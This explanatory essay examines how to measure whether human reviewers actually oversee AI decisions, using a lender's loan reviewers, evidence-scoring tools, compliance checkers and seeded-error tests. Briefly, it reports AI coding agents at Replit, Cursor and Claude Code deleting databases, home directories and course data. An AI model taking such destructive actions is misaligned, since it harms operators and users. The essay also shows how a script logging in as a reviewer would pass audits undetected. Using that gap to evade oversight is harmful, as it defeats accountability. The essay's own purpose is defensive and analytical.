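1. It collects the fragments, such as the application form, the AI's recommendation and R3's click.
2. It puts them in order, using timestamps or recorded links between events.
3. It attributes each fragment to someone or something and joins the fragments into chains.
4. It decides where one decision ends and the next begins. The signs it looks for are a large change in the state of the system, a call to a tool, a human stepping in, and a policy rule taking effect.
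5. It checks whether the fragments supply each property.
6. It reports a verdict for each property, an overall score, and the records that would fill the gaps.

The fourth stage can go badly wrong. Solozobov measured it with an F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false boundaries and equals 1 for a perfect result. Within one software stack (programs that share the same monitoring), the score was 0.84 for a single agent but only 0.13 for several agents working together. When a stage fails, the software reports the failure instead of inventing a plausible chain of events, which is a strength in a tool meant for investigations.

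### How the score is calculated

Each of the seven rows receives a verdict, and each verdict has a weight.

| Verdict | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fillable | The records supply the property | 1 |
| Partially fillable | The records supply some of it | 0.5 by default |
| Structurally unfillable | The records cannot supply it | 0 |
| Opaque | The reasoning is hidden, so the software describes the limits on the decision instead | 1 |
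| Conflicting | The records contradict each other | Not yet scored |

The completeness score is the average of the seven weights:

**completeness = sum of the seven weights ÷ 7**

Solozobov applied the formula to public accounts of three incidents. In July 2025, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database. In August 2025, a user reported on a forum that Cursor, another coding agent, had issued a command to delete everything in the user's home directory. In February 2026, Claude Code wiped the systems of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. The deleted data included two and a half years of student submissions, which the operator later restored from backups.

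All three received the same verdicts. The accounts fully established who acted and what the agent did, and partly established the inputs and the state afterwards. They did not establish which policy applied or what the agent had permission to do. The agent's reasoning was opaque. That gives:

**(2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1) ÷ 7 = 4 ÷ 7 = 57.1%**

The anonymous forum post scored as well as the Replit incident, which the company's chief executive had publicly responded to. The score therefore depends much more on which facts an account covers than on how trustworthy it is.

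The score also depends on weights that nobody has calibrated. The three incidents would score 42.9% if a partial verdict counted as zero and 71.4% if it counted in full.

Giving opaque reasoning full weight is more controversial. Solozobov argues that an auditor should ask whether an agent stayed within its authority, not try to reconstruct what happened inside a neural network. The software therefore replaces the reasoning with an "authorisation envelope" consisting of the information available, the constraints in force and the actions allowed. This is sensible for a language model, whose explanation of its own output may be a rationalisation. But in the three incidents, the public accounts lacked the policy and permissions that make up much of the envelope, yet the reasoning row still received a full point. Without that point, the incidents would score 42.9%.

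Scored roughly by hand, the lender's sample entry gets 3.5 out of 7, or 50%. It fully establishes the action, R3's acceptance of the refusal, which earns one point. The row for R3's reasoning is marked opaque and also earns a full point. Three rows are partial and earn half a point each: the entry gives the data the AI received but not what R3 saw, identifies R3 but doesn't show R3's authority, and records an outcome that no other system has confirmed. The other two rows earn no points because the entry contains nothing about the lending policy or the actions open to R3.

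The lender could raise this score to 100% by recording the screen, R3's approval limit, the policy version and the permitted actions, and by checking the outcome against the loan accounts. These additions are mostly useful, but the score would double even if R3 kept spending 40 seconds on each file.

### Five levels of maturity

DEMM also places an organisation on a five-level scale, borrowed in form from older models of how well companies manage software and data:

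1. Ad hoc: staff assemble the evidence by hand after someone challenges a decision, which takes days or weeks.
2. Process-attested: the organisation has control documents and committees, but staff still reconstruct decisions by hand, in hours or days.
3. Property-instrumented: the software captures the listed properties by design, and reconstruction takes minutes or hours.
4. Sufficiency-tested: the organisation tries out a set of audit questions on its records and notes which ones it can answer.
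5. Continuously attested: the organisation monitors the quality of its evidence and receives an alarm when it drops.

An organisation gets a level for each property, and its overall level is the lowest among the properties that the audit questions test. This is better than the percentage, in which six good rows can make up for a zero. If the lender had no record of who made its decisions and full marks on the other six rows, it would score 86% on completeness but could not claim a high level on a question about identity.

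The overall level still depends on which questions someone chooses to ask. The lender could reach level 5 without any evidence that its reviewers read the files, if no audit question required such evidence. Solozobov warns that organisations could game the rating by reporting a high overall level based on properties the audit will not test, and describes the thresholds as proposals that still need calibrating.

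### Why human approval raises the score

Solozobov ran the software on 140 synthetic scenarios, 20 for each design in the table. "Across stacks" means the work passed between systems with separate monitoring.

| Design | Within one stack | Across stacks |
|---|---|---|
| An agent whose actions a human approves, rejects or edits | 94.3% | 79.3% |
| A single agent | 85.0% | 71.1% |
| Several agents | 67.5% | 53.6% |
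| No agent (fixed rules and a model with an explicit decision point) | 100% | Not tested |

Designs with a human in the loop scored highest of the agentic ones, beating a single agent by 9.3 percentage points within one stack and 8.2 across stacks. Solozobov attributes the ordering to explicit human approvals, which establish who made the decision, whereas delegation between agents makes this less clear.

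Even the best design, which scored 94.3%, lost some points over identity. That score is 6.6 points out of 7, which would fit six full rows and one partial row worth 0.6. The paper reports that these scenarios only partly established identity, because it can be unclear whether the human or the agent was responsible.

None of the eight properties measures whether the approver examined anything. The closest is the decision basis, but the software turns that into a reasoning trace, which it marks as opaque in every scenario, including those with a human approver. The trace earns one full point regardless of what the approver thought about, if anything.

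*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) uses another scale by the same author, which gives a very different impression of human review. It scores systems by the share of six groups of evidence that their design guarantees. A trained model with a human reviewer, roughly what the lender has, scores 0.17 because its design guarantees only one of the six. A system that combines a model with fixed rules scores 0.50, even without mandatory human review. If partial evidence earned half a point, the human-reviewed model would score 0.58. The two scales measure different things, and neither the 94.3% nor the 0.17 is an estimate of how well anyone reviewed.

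### Replacing the reviewer with a script

Solozobov's papers do not test a script as the approver, but the formula is simple enough to work out the result. Suppose the lender gave R3's login to a script that opens each file, waits 40 seconds and accepts the AI's recommendation.

The identity row would not change, because the log would still list R3, with the same authority. The inputs, policy and permitted actions would also be the same. The action would still be an acceptance, and the loan accounts would still confirm the outcome. The reasoning would remain opaque and keep its full point. So the entry for application A-20931 would score 50% whether R3 or the script had accepted the refusal, and 100% in both cases after the lender's improvements. Signing the log would not distinguish the two cases, because the signature would be valid in both.

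The script might even raise the average score, because it would always fill in every field and attach the policy version, which a busy reviewer might not do.

Suppose that scripts replaced all five reviewers. If the reviewers had been a careful team whose 400 overrides were all correct, wrong decisions would rise from 100 to 500 a month, and the completeness score would not fall. An auditor could easily see in the monthly log that the override rate had dropped to zero, but DEMM would not detect the drop because it scores each decision separately.

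Solozobov's results come close to this test. The human-in-the-loop scenarios scored 94.3%, even though a program generated them and no person approved anything in them.

A more honest lender could give the script its own account. An investigator would then see from the log that no human had reviewed the loan. The identity row could still receive full marks, since it is scored on whether the records identify who or what acted, not on whether the actor was human. The score would fall only if the records did not show that the script had authority to act.

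DEMM can be defended because its method allows any question. If an auditor asked whether R3 had read the bank statements, a careful user of the method would have to answer that the evidence was insufficient. But someone has to ask, and the list of properties does not prompt them to. Solozobov also acknowledges that the value of an override depends on whether it is substantive or ceremonial, and that the framework cannot distinguish the two from trace data.

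### Why complete records can hide empty oversight

A tool that looks for missing records works when a failure causes records to be missing, but poor reviewing often produces a complete log. Each time R3 misses an error, the software records an ordinary acceptance with every field filled in.

Solozobov describes the same problem in fraud detection. A customer's recent transactions fail to reach the system, so a payment that should have had a risk score of 0.85 gets 0.62, too low to trigger a review. Nobody opens a case, and the record looks the same as one for a harmless payment. Solozobov calls the resulting archive "technically complete but epistemically empty". False alarms are easier to find because they tend to lead to reviews and appeals, if the people affected have a practical way to appeal.

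The lender might discover a wrong refusal if the applicant complains. A complete log would then help trace the error, but the log's completeness would not have revealed it.

### What Solozobov claims for the method

Solozobov acknowledges that these results test whether the software works as specified, not whether its verdicts are right. Solozobov wrote the theory of how evidence breaks down, the generator that produced the scenarios and the rules that scored them, so the ranking of the designs was bound to agree with the theory. No independent person or system checked the verdicts, and the three real incidents are dramatic failures reconstructed from public accounts.

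The paper also states that DEMM does not establish legal compliance and that the AI Act sets no numerical threshold for completeness. A low score is at most a warning sign. When a record is missing, the software cannot determine whether nobody created it or a fault lost it before it reached the log.

### Testing the tools with DEMM-Bench

Solozobov built DEMM-Bench to measure how often simple checks commit the container fallacy. Its 64 artificial cases cover eight kinds of record, each in eight conditions. In one condition, the evidence is complete. In the other seven, a program has damaged it, for example by removing the policy or the proof of authority, or by making the records inconsistent about who acted. Only the eight complete cases count as having sufficient evidence.

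A check "overclaims" when it passes a case with insufficient evidence. The table compares five simple checks with a scorer that judges each property separately.

| Check | Cases passed | Cases wrongly passed | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a trace? | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| Is there a record in a valid format? | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| Is there a ledger entry or similar signed record? | 40 | 32 | 50% |
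| Are four standard types of document all present? | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Does the record pass the validity test for its own type? | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Property-level scorer | 8 | 0 | 0% |

The first three checks often commit the fallacy, but the percentages don't estimate how often this happens in real organisations, because Solozobov deliberately made 56 of the 64 cases insufficient. A check that passed everything would overclaim on 87.5% of them. The next two checks also look only at documents and formats, and they did as well as the property-level scorer. The failures here came from checking too leniently for the presence of a record, and a stricter checklist was enough to avoid the problem in these cases.

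The property-level scorer is supposed to be more useful because it can identify what is missing. It made 512 judgments, one for each property in each case, and got 288 (56.25%) right. Yet its overall verdict was correct in all 64 cases. A single gap is enough to fail a case, so the scorer can correctly fail a case while misjudging which properties are missing.

The scorer's accuracy was lowest for the action boundary, at 25%. Its accuracy for actor identity was 75%, the same as if it had always marked the identity as established. A lender that used the scorer to decide which fields to add could easily spend money on the wrong ones.

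The correct answers also come from rules, not from human experts. Two labelling passes agreed perfectly, but both applied the same rules, so their agreement shows only that the labelling is repeatable. Solozobov says the benchmark should change if human auditors later disagree with it systematically.

The more important limitation for human oversight is that all seven kinds of damage in the 64 cases remove evidence or introduce contradictions. No case is a complete record of an approval that someone gave without looking. Under the benchmark's rules, such a record would count as complete, and a tool that passed it would be marked correct. A tool could therefore get a perfect result on DEMM-Bench and still fail to notice that a script had replaced R3.

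### Tools that map records to the law

Other tools link records to articles of the AI Act. The governance platform described in *Traccia* can label each exported record with the relevant articles, such as Article 12 for logging or Article 14 for human oversight. It then bundles the records, incident reports and reviews into a hashed "evidence package".

The paper's worked example is an AI assistant for loan approvals. Before an application reaches the AI, the platform blocks attempts to manipulate the AI and removes some personal data. The platform then records the AI's recommendation, and a reviewer examines the exported trace. According to the paper, recording the reviewer's approval puts Article 14's requirement into operation.

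A label like this helps people find documents, but it shows only what a record is about. An approval that the lender's script submitted under R3's name would get the same Article 14 label as a careful review. The platform looks for some missing safeguards by working out what an agent can do and listing the protections that agent lacks, but it has no comparable check for a reviewer who pays no attention.

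Most of the paper's authors work for Algen.AI, and they present compliance evidence as something an application can produce just by running, without extra compliance code. That may be true of logs, but it is much less plausible for human oversight, which requires someone to do the reviewing. The paper does say that the platform cannot replace an organisation's compliance processes and that confirming legal conformity is outside its scope.

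*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called GapToCompliance that analyzes answers to compliance questionnaires instead of logs. It sorts shortcomings into 20 types and suggests remedies. It first searches for telltale phrases, then uses a language model for ambiguous answers. For instance, a "yes" followed by "on the roadmap" can still count as a gap.

Five of its types concern logging and five concern human oversight. The oversight types cover measures that are not fully in place, an inadequate interface, no timely way to override the AI, no automatic alerts, and overseers who lack information about the system. These types are closer to the wording of Article 14 than DEMM's properties are, but they describe the conditions for oversight, not how well anyone performs it.

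The researchers tested the tool on 41 answers about nine AI systems. It achieved an F1 score of 0.831 for identifying the exact type of gap, compared with 0.533 for the best alternative. It made no errors in spotting logs kept for too short a time, which only required comparing a stated period with the six-month minimum. Its F1 score was 0.68 for judging whether overseers had the knowledge they needed, partly because that requirement differs so much from one workplace to another.

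These scores measure the tool's agreement with two experts who labelled the same questionnaire answers. If the lender wrote that its reviewers had full training and could override any recommendation, the tool would probably find no gap in oversight, and both experts might agree. The lender's answer would not show that the average review took 40 seconds. Driouich and colleagues warn of "over-reliance and false assurance" and say that qualified professionals should review their tool's output.

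### Online compliance checkers

Many organisations will start with a simpler tool, such as a compliance checker. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 publicly available checkers, most of them questionnaires. Ten covered whether a system is high-risk, but only five covered human oversight under Article 14, and four covered record-keeping under Article 12.

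The most common type of tool is a questionnaire in which each answer determines the next question. None of the six examples of this type covered either article. A few multiple-choice questions can help to classify a system, but assessing oversight requires evidence about how an organisation works. The omission may be acceptable in a tool that promises only to classify, but it becomes a problem if the lender treats the report as a full assessment.

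Two of the checkers gave compliance scores, but it was not always clear what the scores were based on. Such a score may come from the user's own answers or from matching documents against a list, without any test of the AI system. None of the 12 visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete and consistent before drawing a legal conclusion. Users could reword their answers until they got a better result. Tao and colleagues conclude that the checkers are useful for initial orientation but may create a false sense of compliance.

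One checker, COMPL-AI, bases its scores on tests of the AI model, including tests of how well it resists cyberattacks. Test results are stronger evidence about the model than questionnaire answers, but the lender can't use them to learn how R3 performs, because R3 does not take part in the tests.

Better language models may read compliance documents more accurately. AIReg-Bench, which Tao and colleagues cite as related work, tests whether language models can assess AI Act compliance from excerpts of technical documentation. But even a model that read every document correctly would be judging only a written description. The lender's manual could describe an excellent review procedure that its staff do not follow.

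### Why the tools are still worth using

The best argument for evidence-scoring tools is that some inquiries are impossible without the records these tools look for. Solozobov points out that people can disagree about who should be responsible for an automated decision, but whatever their answer, they need to be able to reconstruct what happened. If they can't, a court has little basis for dividing liability, and the person affected has little to challenge.

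The public accounts of the three incidents, for example, show that an agent did something destructive, but not under what rules it was allowed to do so. DEMM identifies the missing facts and recommends the kinds of record that would supply them next time. An organisation that ran such a check before an incident could add the records while that was still easy.

The same applies to the lender. Suppose the applicant in case A-20931 complains after a year, and the lender has not kept the version of the lending policy that R3 was supposed to apply. Even an expert who read the whole file might be unable to say whether R3 had followed it. A tool that had flagged the missing policy would have helped the applicant, although it could not have shown whether the refusal was right.

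Low scores are therefore easier to interpret than high ones, if the tool has read the records correctly. If no record links a decision to an authorised person, the lender cannot prove from its records that an authorised person reviewed it. An investigator can find out who accepted the refusal, under which rules and with what authority, when every field is present, and can then ask whether R3 should have noticed the applicant's summer wages.

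The lender would get the most from such a tool by using the verdict for each property and ignoring the average. It could also add a question to the list about what evidence there is that reviewers catch wrong recommendations. With its current log, the correct verdict on that question would be that the evidence is insufficient.

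## How can the quality of oversight be measured directly?

To find out how many errors its reviewers catch, the lender has to know which recommendations were wrong. It can put known errors into the queue, or ask experienced staff to decide a sample of cases again afterwards. It can also compare results with and without the reviewers, and time how quickly they can stop the system.

These tests can separate the careful team, which read its files, from the random team, which did not, although their logs looked the same. On average, the tests would give these results:

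| Measurement | Careful team | Random team |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides in the log | 400 | 400 |
| Seeded errors caught, out of 50 | 40 | 2 |
| Wrong decisions found by rechecking 300 accepted cases | 3 | 15 |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 cases (50 with the AI alone) | 10 | 86 |

### Checklists and tests

An inspector might never ask for direct measurements of oversight quality. In a position paper, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect checks under the AI Act to fall somewhere between two extremes. At one extreme, an auditor uses a checklist to check whether overseers have been told that people tend to overtrust AI, whether they have had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. At the other, researchers observe overseers for a set period and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when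 necessary and override the recommendations they should.

Checklists are inexpensive and auditors already know how to use them, but the lender could tick all three boxes for either team. Someone could also always add another item, such as one about the overseers' skills or the length of their shifts. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the organisation justifies its choices afterwards.

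Tests give direct evidence of whether oversight works, and they can compare several ways of organising it. But they need people who know how to design and interpret studies. A result from one workplace may not hold in another, and it's unclear whether an organisation should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running a test when the checklist does not give a clear enough answer. That would be the wrong trigger for the lender, because the random team's checklist would look clear. It would make more sense to test wherever a missed error could do serious harm. The objection about cost is also weaker for a lender than for a maker of self-driving cars, because a basic test of loan reviewers takes a few days of experienced staff time.

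### Planting errors in the queue

The lender could run a seeded-error test like this:

1. Experienced staff pick 50 old applications on which they all agree about the right decision, and change the names and other identifying details.
2. They attach a wrong recommendation to each one, imitating mistakes the AI really makes, such as treating a seasonal worker's winter gap as a job loss.
3. The software slips these cases into the ordinary queue at random times during the month, ten for each reviewer.
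4. It records the reviewers' decisions but blocks any letter or payment that would follow from them.
5. The lender counts the overrides.

If the reviewers override 40 of the 50, their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. If they override two, it is 4%, with an interval of about 1% to 13%. Fifty cases are enough to tell the two teams apart but too few to judge individual reviewers, because a reviewer who caught eight out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from 49% to 94%.

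The test does not measure the false override rate, so a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would get full marks. The lender should therefore add old cases with *correct* recommendations. *EduPanel* (2026) did something similar with an AI that grades teaching videos. It planted errors in the AI's output and asked experts to check the output. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, so they could tell the two apart to some extent but missed more than half of the errors.

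The experts in that study revised their own ratings almost as often after correct outputs (17% of ratings) as after planted errors (21%). An expert who spots that the AI is wrong may have no reason to change a rating that was already right, so this is not necessarily a failure. Whoever designs a test therefore has to decide what counts as catching an error. For the lender it should be an override, because a reviewer who doubts a refusal but accepts it anyway has not helped the applicant.

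Step 4 matters most for safety. If the lender attached wrong recommendations to live applications, a reviewer who missed one could wrongly deny a real person a loan. Using old applications under new names avoids that, but reviewers may recognize them as tests, for instance if the credit bureau has no record of the applicant. Reviewers may also share a list of the test cases. Ghanem recommends keeping test sets secret and rotating them, though mainly to stop attackers from learning what they contain.

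### What airports have learned

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. With threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and records whether the security officer notices. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces its basic principle to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection. Many countries now require the technique, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger.

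*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a system that gives the officer immediate feedback. A message appears when the officer finds a projected item, misses one, or raises an alarm when no item was projected. After a projected item, the officer has to examine the same bag again without it, in case it also contains a real threat.

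Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined whether the scores are meaningful, using 1,199,838 projected images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The machines added a threat image to 2.9% of bags.

They first asked how many images it takes to tell good officers from bad ones. They split each officer's results into two random halves and compared the scores. About 100 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers and 30% was chance. That is adequate for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, they recommend at least 0.8. A standard formula describes how reliability grows when a test becomes *k* times as long:

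**new reliability = *k* × old reliability ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability)**

Doubling the test from 100 images to 200 would therefore raise its reliability from 0.7 to 0.82. At ten seeded errors a month, R3 would need ten months to reach 100. If the lender seeded errors at the airport's rate of 2.9%, R3 would see 58 a month and reach 100 in under two months. The figure of 100 is only a rough guide for loans, because reliability also depends on how much the reviewers differ from one another.

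Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who scored higher on projected images were also more likely to find the real items, with the odds rising by almost half for each standard deviation in score. This is good evidence that a seeded test can measure the skill it is supposed to measure, and few other fields have comparable evidence.

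But the projected items were easier to find than the real ones. Officers found 79% of the real items, while their average score on projected images was higher and approached or passed 90% in the later years. An officer who finds 90% of projected threats therefore can't be expected to find 90% of real ones. The gap may arise partly because some projected images look fake. In an earlier study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, officers judged about a third of them unrealistic.

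The test also became less informative as the average score rose, because the officers' scores bunched near the top. By the last six months, it took 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7. Scores may have risen because the officers improved or because they came to recognise the images, only about a tenth of which the airport replaced each year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average nears 90%. The lender would need to replace its easiest errors in the same way.

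Seeding changes performance as well as measuring it. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Real bombs almost never appear, so projected ones give officers something to find. One in 20 of the files the lender's reviewers check already contains an error, so adding 50 more errors among 10,000 files would hardly change how common errors are. But the reviewers might read more carefully if they knew some files were tests, and then the measured catch rate would hold only while the lender kept testing.

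### Confident reviewers who missed the error

*Looks Fine to Me*, a study of people supervising a coding agent, shows in detail how reviewers miss seeded errors. Its 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed a visible check in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the requirements. The instructions had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

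Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 failed tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks they failed and 10.8 minutes on those they got right.

Hardly anyone had simply waved the code through. The researchers traced what participants did in each of the 71 tasks:

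| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the remaining two defects without going through all of these stages.

One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Running the example supplied with the task or trying a cancelled charge would not. An ordinary log would record all three as test runs. In five tasks, participants had the evidence in front of them but did not realise what it meant.

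The result depended heavily on which error the researchers planted. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task. The lender's 80% would likewise apply only to the kinds of error it planted. If those were mostly missing payslips, while the AI's real mistakes were mostly about seasonal work, the figure could be far too high. The best errors to plant are real ones that staff have found by rechecking old cases, although these leave out any errors that the recheck also missed.

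Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. One explained that failing a task they had felt sure about made them suspect a trap. Practice may have helped too. Either way, a lender that announced a one-off test would probably overestimate the quality of its usual oversight.

The catch rate rose with skill at the task itself. It was 17% for beginners in Python, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this holds for loans, the lender should choose reviewers who are good at judging loans, even if they have rarely used AI.

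*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most controlled studies of oversight for using artificial tasks and proxy measures. The coding study is open to that criticism, and one participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes. Seeding the lender's own queue largely avoids the problem, since the reviewers would be doing their normal jobs.

### Rechecking accepted cases

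The lender can also look for real errors among the AI recommendations its reviewers accepted. It picks 300 of the month's 9,600 acceptances at random, and experienced staff decide those cases again from the full file. These staff should not see the AI's recommendation or the original decision, and the lender should mix in some overridden cases so that they cannot guess the original decision.

The careful team missed 100 errors, about 1% of its acceptances, so the sample would contain about three errors. The random team missed 480, or 5%, so the sample would contain about 15. Reviewers cannot spot this test because it happens after they have decided. It also doesn't require anyone to invent a convincing mistake.

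What it measures is the share of accepted cases that are wrong. To get the catch rate, the lender must also recheck the overrides:

**catch rate = errors overridden ÷ (errors overridden + errors accepted)**

At a rate of three errors in 300, all 9,600 acceptances would contain about 96 errors. If the staff confirm that all 400 overrides were right, the careful team's catch rate is 400 ÷ 496, or 81%. The random team's is 20 ÷ 500, or 4%. The careful team's estimate is less precise than the one from seeding, because three errors in 300 are compatible with a true error rate of 0.3% to 2.9%, which puts the catch rate between 59% and 92%. At four minutes a file, checking the 300 acceptances would take 20 hours and checking the 400 overrides another 27.

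If the lender both plants errors and rechecks decisions, it can compare the results. Ghanem proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on the machine's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted independently. A ratio of one means the machine's errors are no harder to catch than the planted ones. If the lender's reviewers missed 20% of the planted errors and, judging by the rechecks, 60% of the AI's real errors, the ratio would be three. Either the planted errors were too easy, or the AI's mistakes are ones that people also tend to make. In both cases, the lender should rely on the 60% figure.

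Rechecking works badly when the experts themselves make mistakes. If they are wrong about 2% of files, they would wrongly report about six errors in a sample of 300, twice as many as the careful team really made. A second expert should review every case where the first disagrees with the original decision. Even this probably won't always resolve the disagreement, since in the Seoul study of prescribing alerts, three clinicians agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant.

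Some questions have no agreed answer. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions, and that a decision cannot satisfy all of them at once. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a court cannot find that automation bias distorted a decision without knowing what the decision would have been otherwise, and that the provider and the overseer may have different ideas of what is fair. The paper concludes that for now expert testimony is probably the only workable way to prove such bias.

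This seems too pessimistic about clear-cut errors. If R3 accepts 48 of 50 refusals that every experienced colleague would reverse, the problem is clear without a theory of fairness. But the paper is right that a missed error does not prove automation bias. R3 might have made the same mistake without the AI, and finding out requires a comparison with unaided decisions.

### Comparing results with and without the reviewer

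Part of the comparison is easy when the decision is a plain approval or refusal. The lender takes 1,000 past applications, has experts determine the right answers, and counts how often the AI's recommendation was wrong and how often the final decision was wrong. The AI alone would make about 50 mistakes, compared with ten after review by the careful team and 86 after review by the random team.

This doesn't show what the reviewers would have decided without the AI, because they have already seen its recommendation. To find that out, the lender has to divide reviewers or cases at random between review with the AI and review without it. It should use past applications for any group in which the AI decides alone, because live applicants would otherwise lose the human oversight that the AI Act will require. This is the most time-consuming of the tests, since settling 1,000 answers at four minutes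 each would take 67 hours.

The experiment with hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, shows how to do this for lending. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 528 members of the public as applicants and lent each of them 100 units of play money, convertible into real money. The loan grew to 300 units, and the borrower chose how much to return. The researchers therefore knew how much every applicant would repay, including any the professionals rejected. For the hiring half of the experiment, they counted how many sums each applicant could do in five minutes.

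They then divided the 1,411 professionals into three groups. One had no AI, one had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Yet even when its advice strongly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Their judgment cancelled out the benefit of the advice, and they earned no more than the group without AI, though someone who saw only the log might have admired their independence. The benefit of the advice may be overstated, because the researchers trained the AI on the same 528 applicants and had no separate set of people to test it on.

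The group without AI was also essential for detecting bias. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With the generic AI they favoured men, and with the fair AI the difference disappeared. So the advice shifted their choices even though they often rejected it, and a count of overrides could not have shown this. In later interviews, participants said they lacked feedback on whether their decisions were right. A lender could provide some of this feedback by telling reviewers how they did on seeded cases.

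Other comparisons have given quite different results. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues) studied how biased recommendations affect hiring. In the study, 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs from equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). Without AI, or with neutral AI, they picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With a biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026). They may have followed the AI so closely because the candidates were equally qualified, so they had little else to base their choice on.

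Review can also make outcomes fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored the gender balance of candidates in recruitment, with higher scores meaning fairer results. The AI's own recommendations scored at most 0.699, but the candidates recruiters picked from them scored 0.791. Recruiters who searched without the AI reached 0.813, and those who searched by hand after looking at its recommendations scored highest. The scores do not measure whether the recruiters found good employees. Because results vary so much, the lender cannot use a figure from another study for its own reviewers.

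Comparisons are also useful for testing changes to the review process. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that stated a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A lender that judged a new review screen only by speed and staff feedback could therefore adopt one that doesn't make its reviewers more accurate.

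A lender might also want to know how many cases need human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of medical records with known answers. Two systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. For the AI and its human reviewers to reach 76% accuracy together, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases but only 29.6% of the second's. The method chooses a review policy on one set of cases and confirms it on another, which guards against a lucky result. But it needs a model of how the human reviewers perform, which the lender would have to get from its own tests.

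### Timing the stop function

Under Article 14, overseers should also be able to interrupt the system, which none of the tests so far covers. The lender could test this with a stop drill, in which it takes a copy of its system and, without warning the reviewers, makes the AI refuse everyone who rents their home. It would then record when the fault began, when somebody noticed, when they pressed stop, and when the AI made its last recommendation.

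At 10,000 recommendations a month, the AI produces about one a minute during working hours. Suppose the reviewers take 90 minutes to notice the fault, five to find a manager who can authorise a halt, and ten to carry it out. By then the AI has made about 110 more recommendations. The drill would also show that most of the delay was in noticing the fault, so a faster stop button would save almost no time.

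Ghanem proposes logging such drills and judging the delay against how soon the harm would take effect. If the lender sends its refusal letters at 5 p.m., a 105-minute delay is acceptable for a fault that starts at 10 a.m. but too long for one that starts at 4 p.m. Ghanem reports no results from real drills.

A drill can easily make oversight look better than it is. If the manager announces it, it tests the stop button but not whether anyone would notice the fault. If it is run on a copy of the system, the copy may stop cleanly even though the live system would go on processing decisions already in the queue. Testing the live system would show whether that happens, but it would delay real applicants, so the lender might do it once, at a quiet time. A team that reacts quickly in a drill may still be poor at spotting single errors, because a sudden run of refusals is much more obvious than one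 misread bank statement.

### Using the logs to interpret the tests

A catch rate applies to the conditions of the test, and the log can show whether ordinary work happens under similar conditions. Airport researchers have combined test results with work records. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of threat image projection in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. The hits and misses came from the projected images, but records of the officers' work were needed to link them to time and workload.

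The lender could do something similar with review times. Suppose its reviewers caught 38 of the 40 seeded errors on which they spent at least a minute (95%), and two of the ten they decided faster (20%). Overall, that is 80%. Now suppose the log shows that only a fifth of ordinary reviews last a minute or more. If time had the same effect on ordinary cases, the expected catch rate would be:

**0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 20% = 35%**

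This estimate is rough because it relies on only ten fast decisions and because reviewers slow down when they notice something odd, so long reviews may be partly a result of catching errors. The seeded cases with correct recommendations help with the second problem, since they contain nothing odd. If reviewers spend two minutes on those and 40 seconds on ordinary files, they can probably tell which cases are tests, and the lender should discount the 80%.

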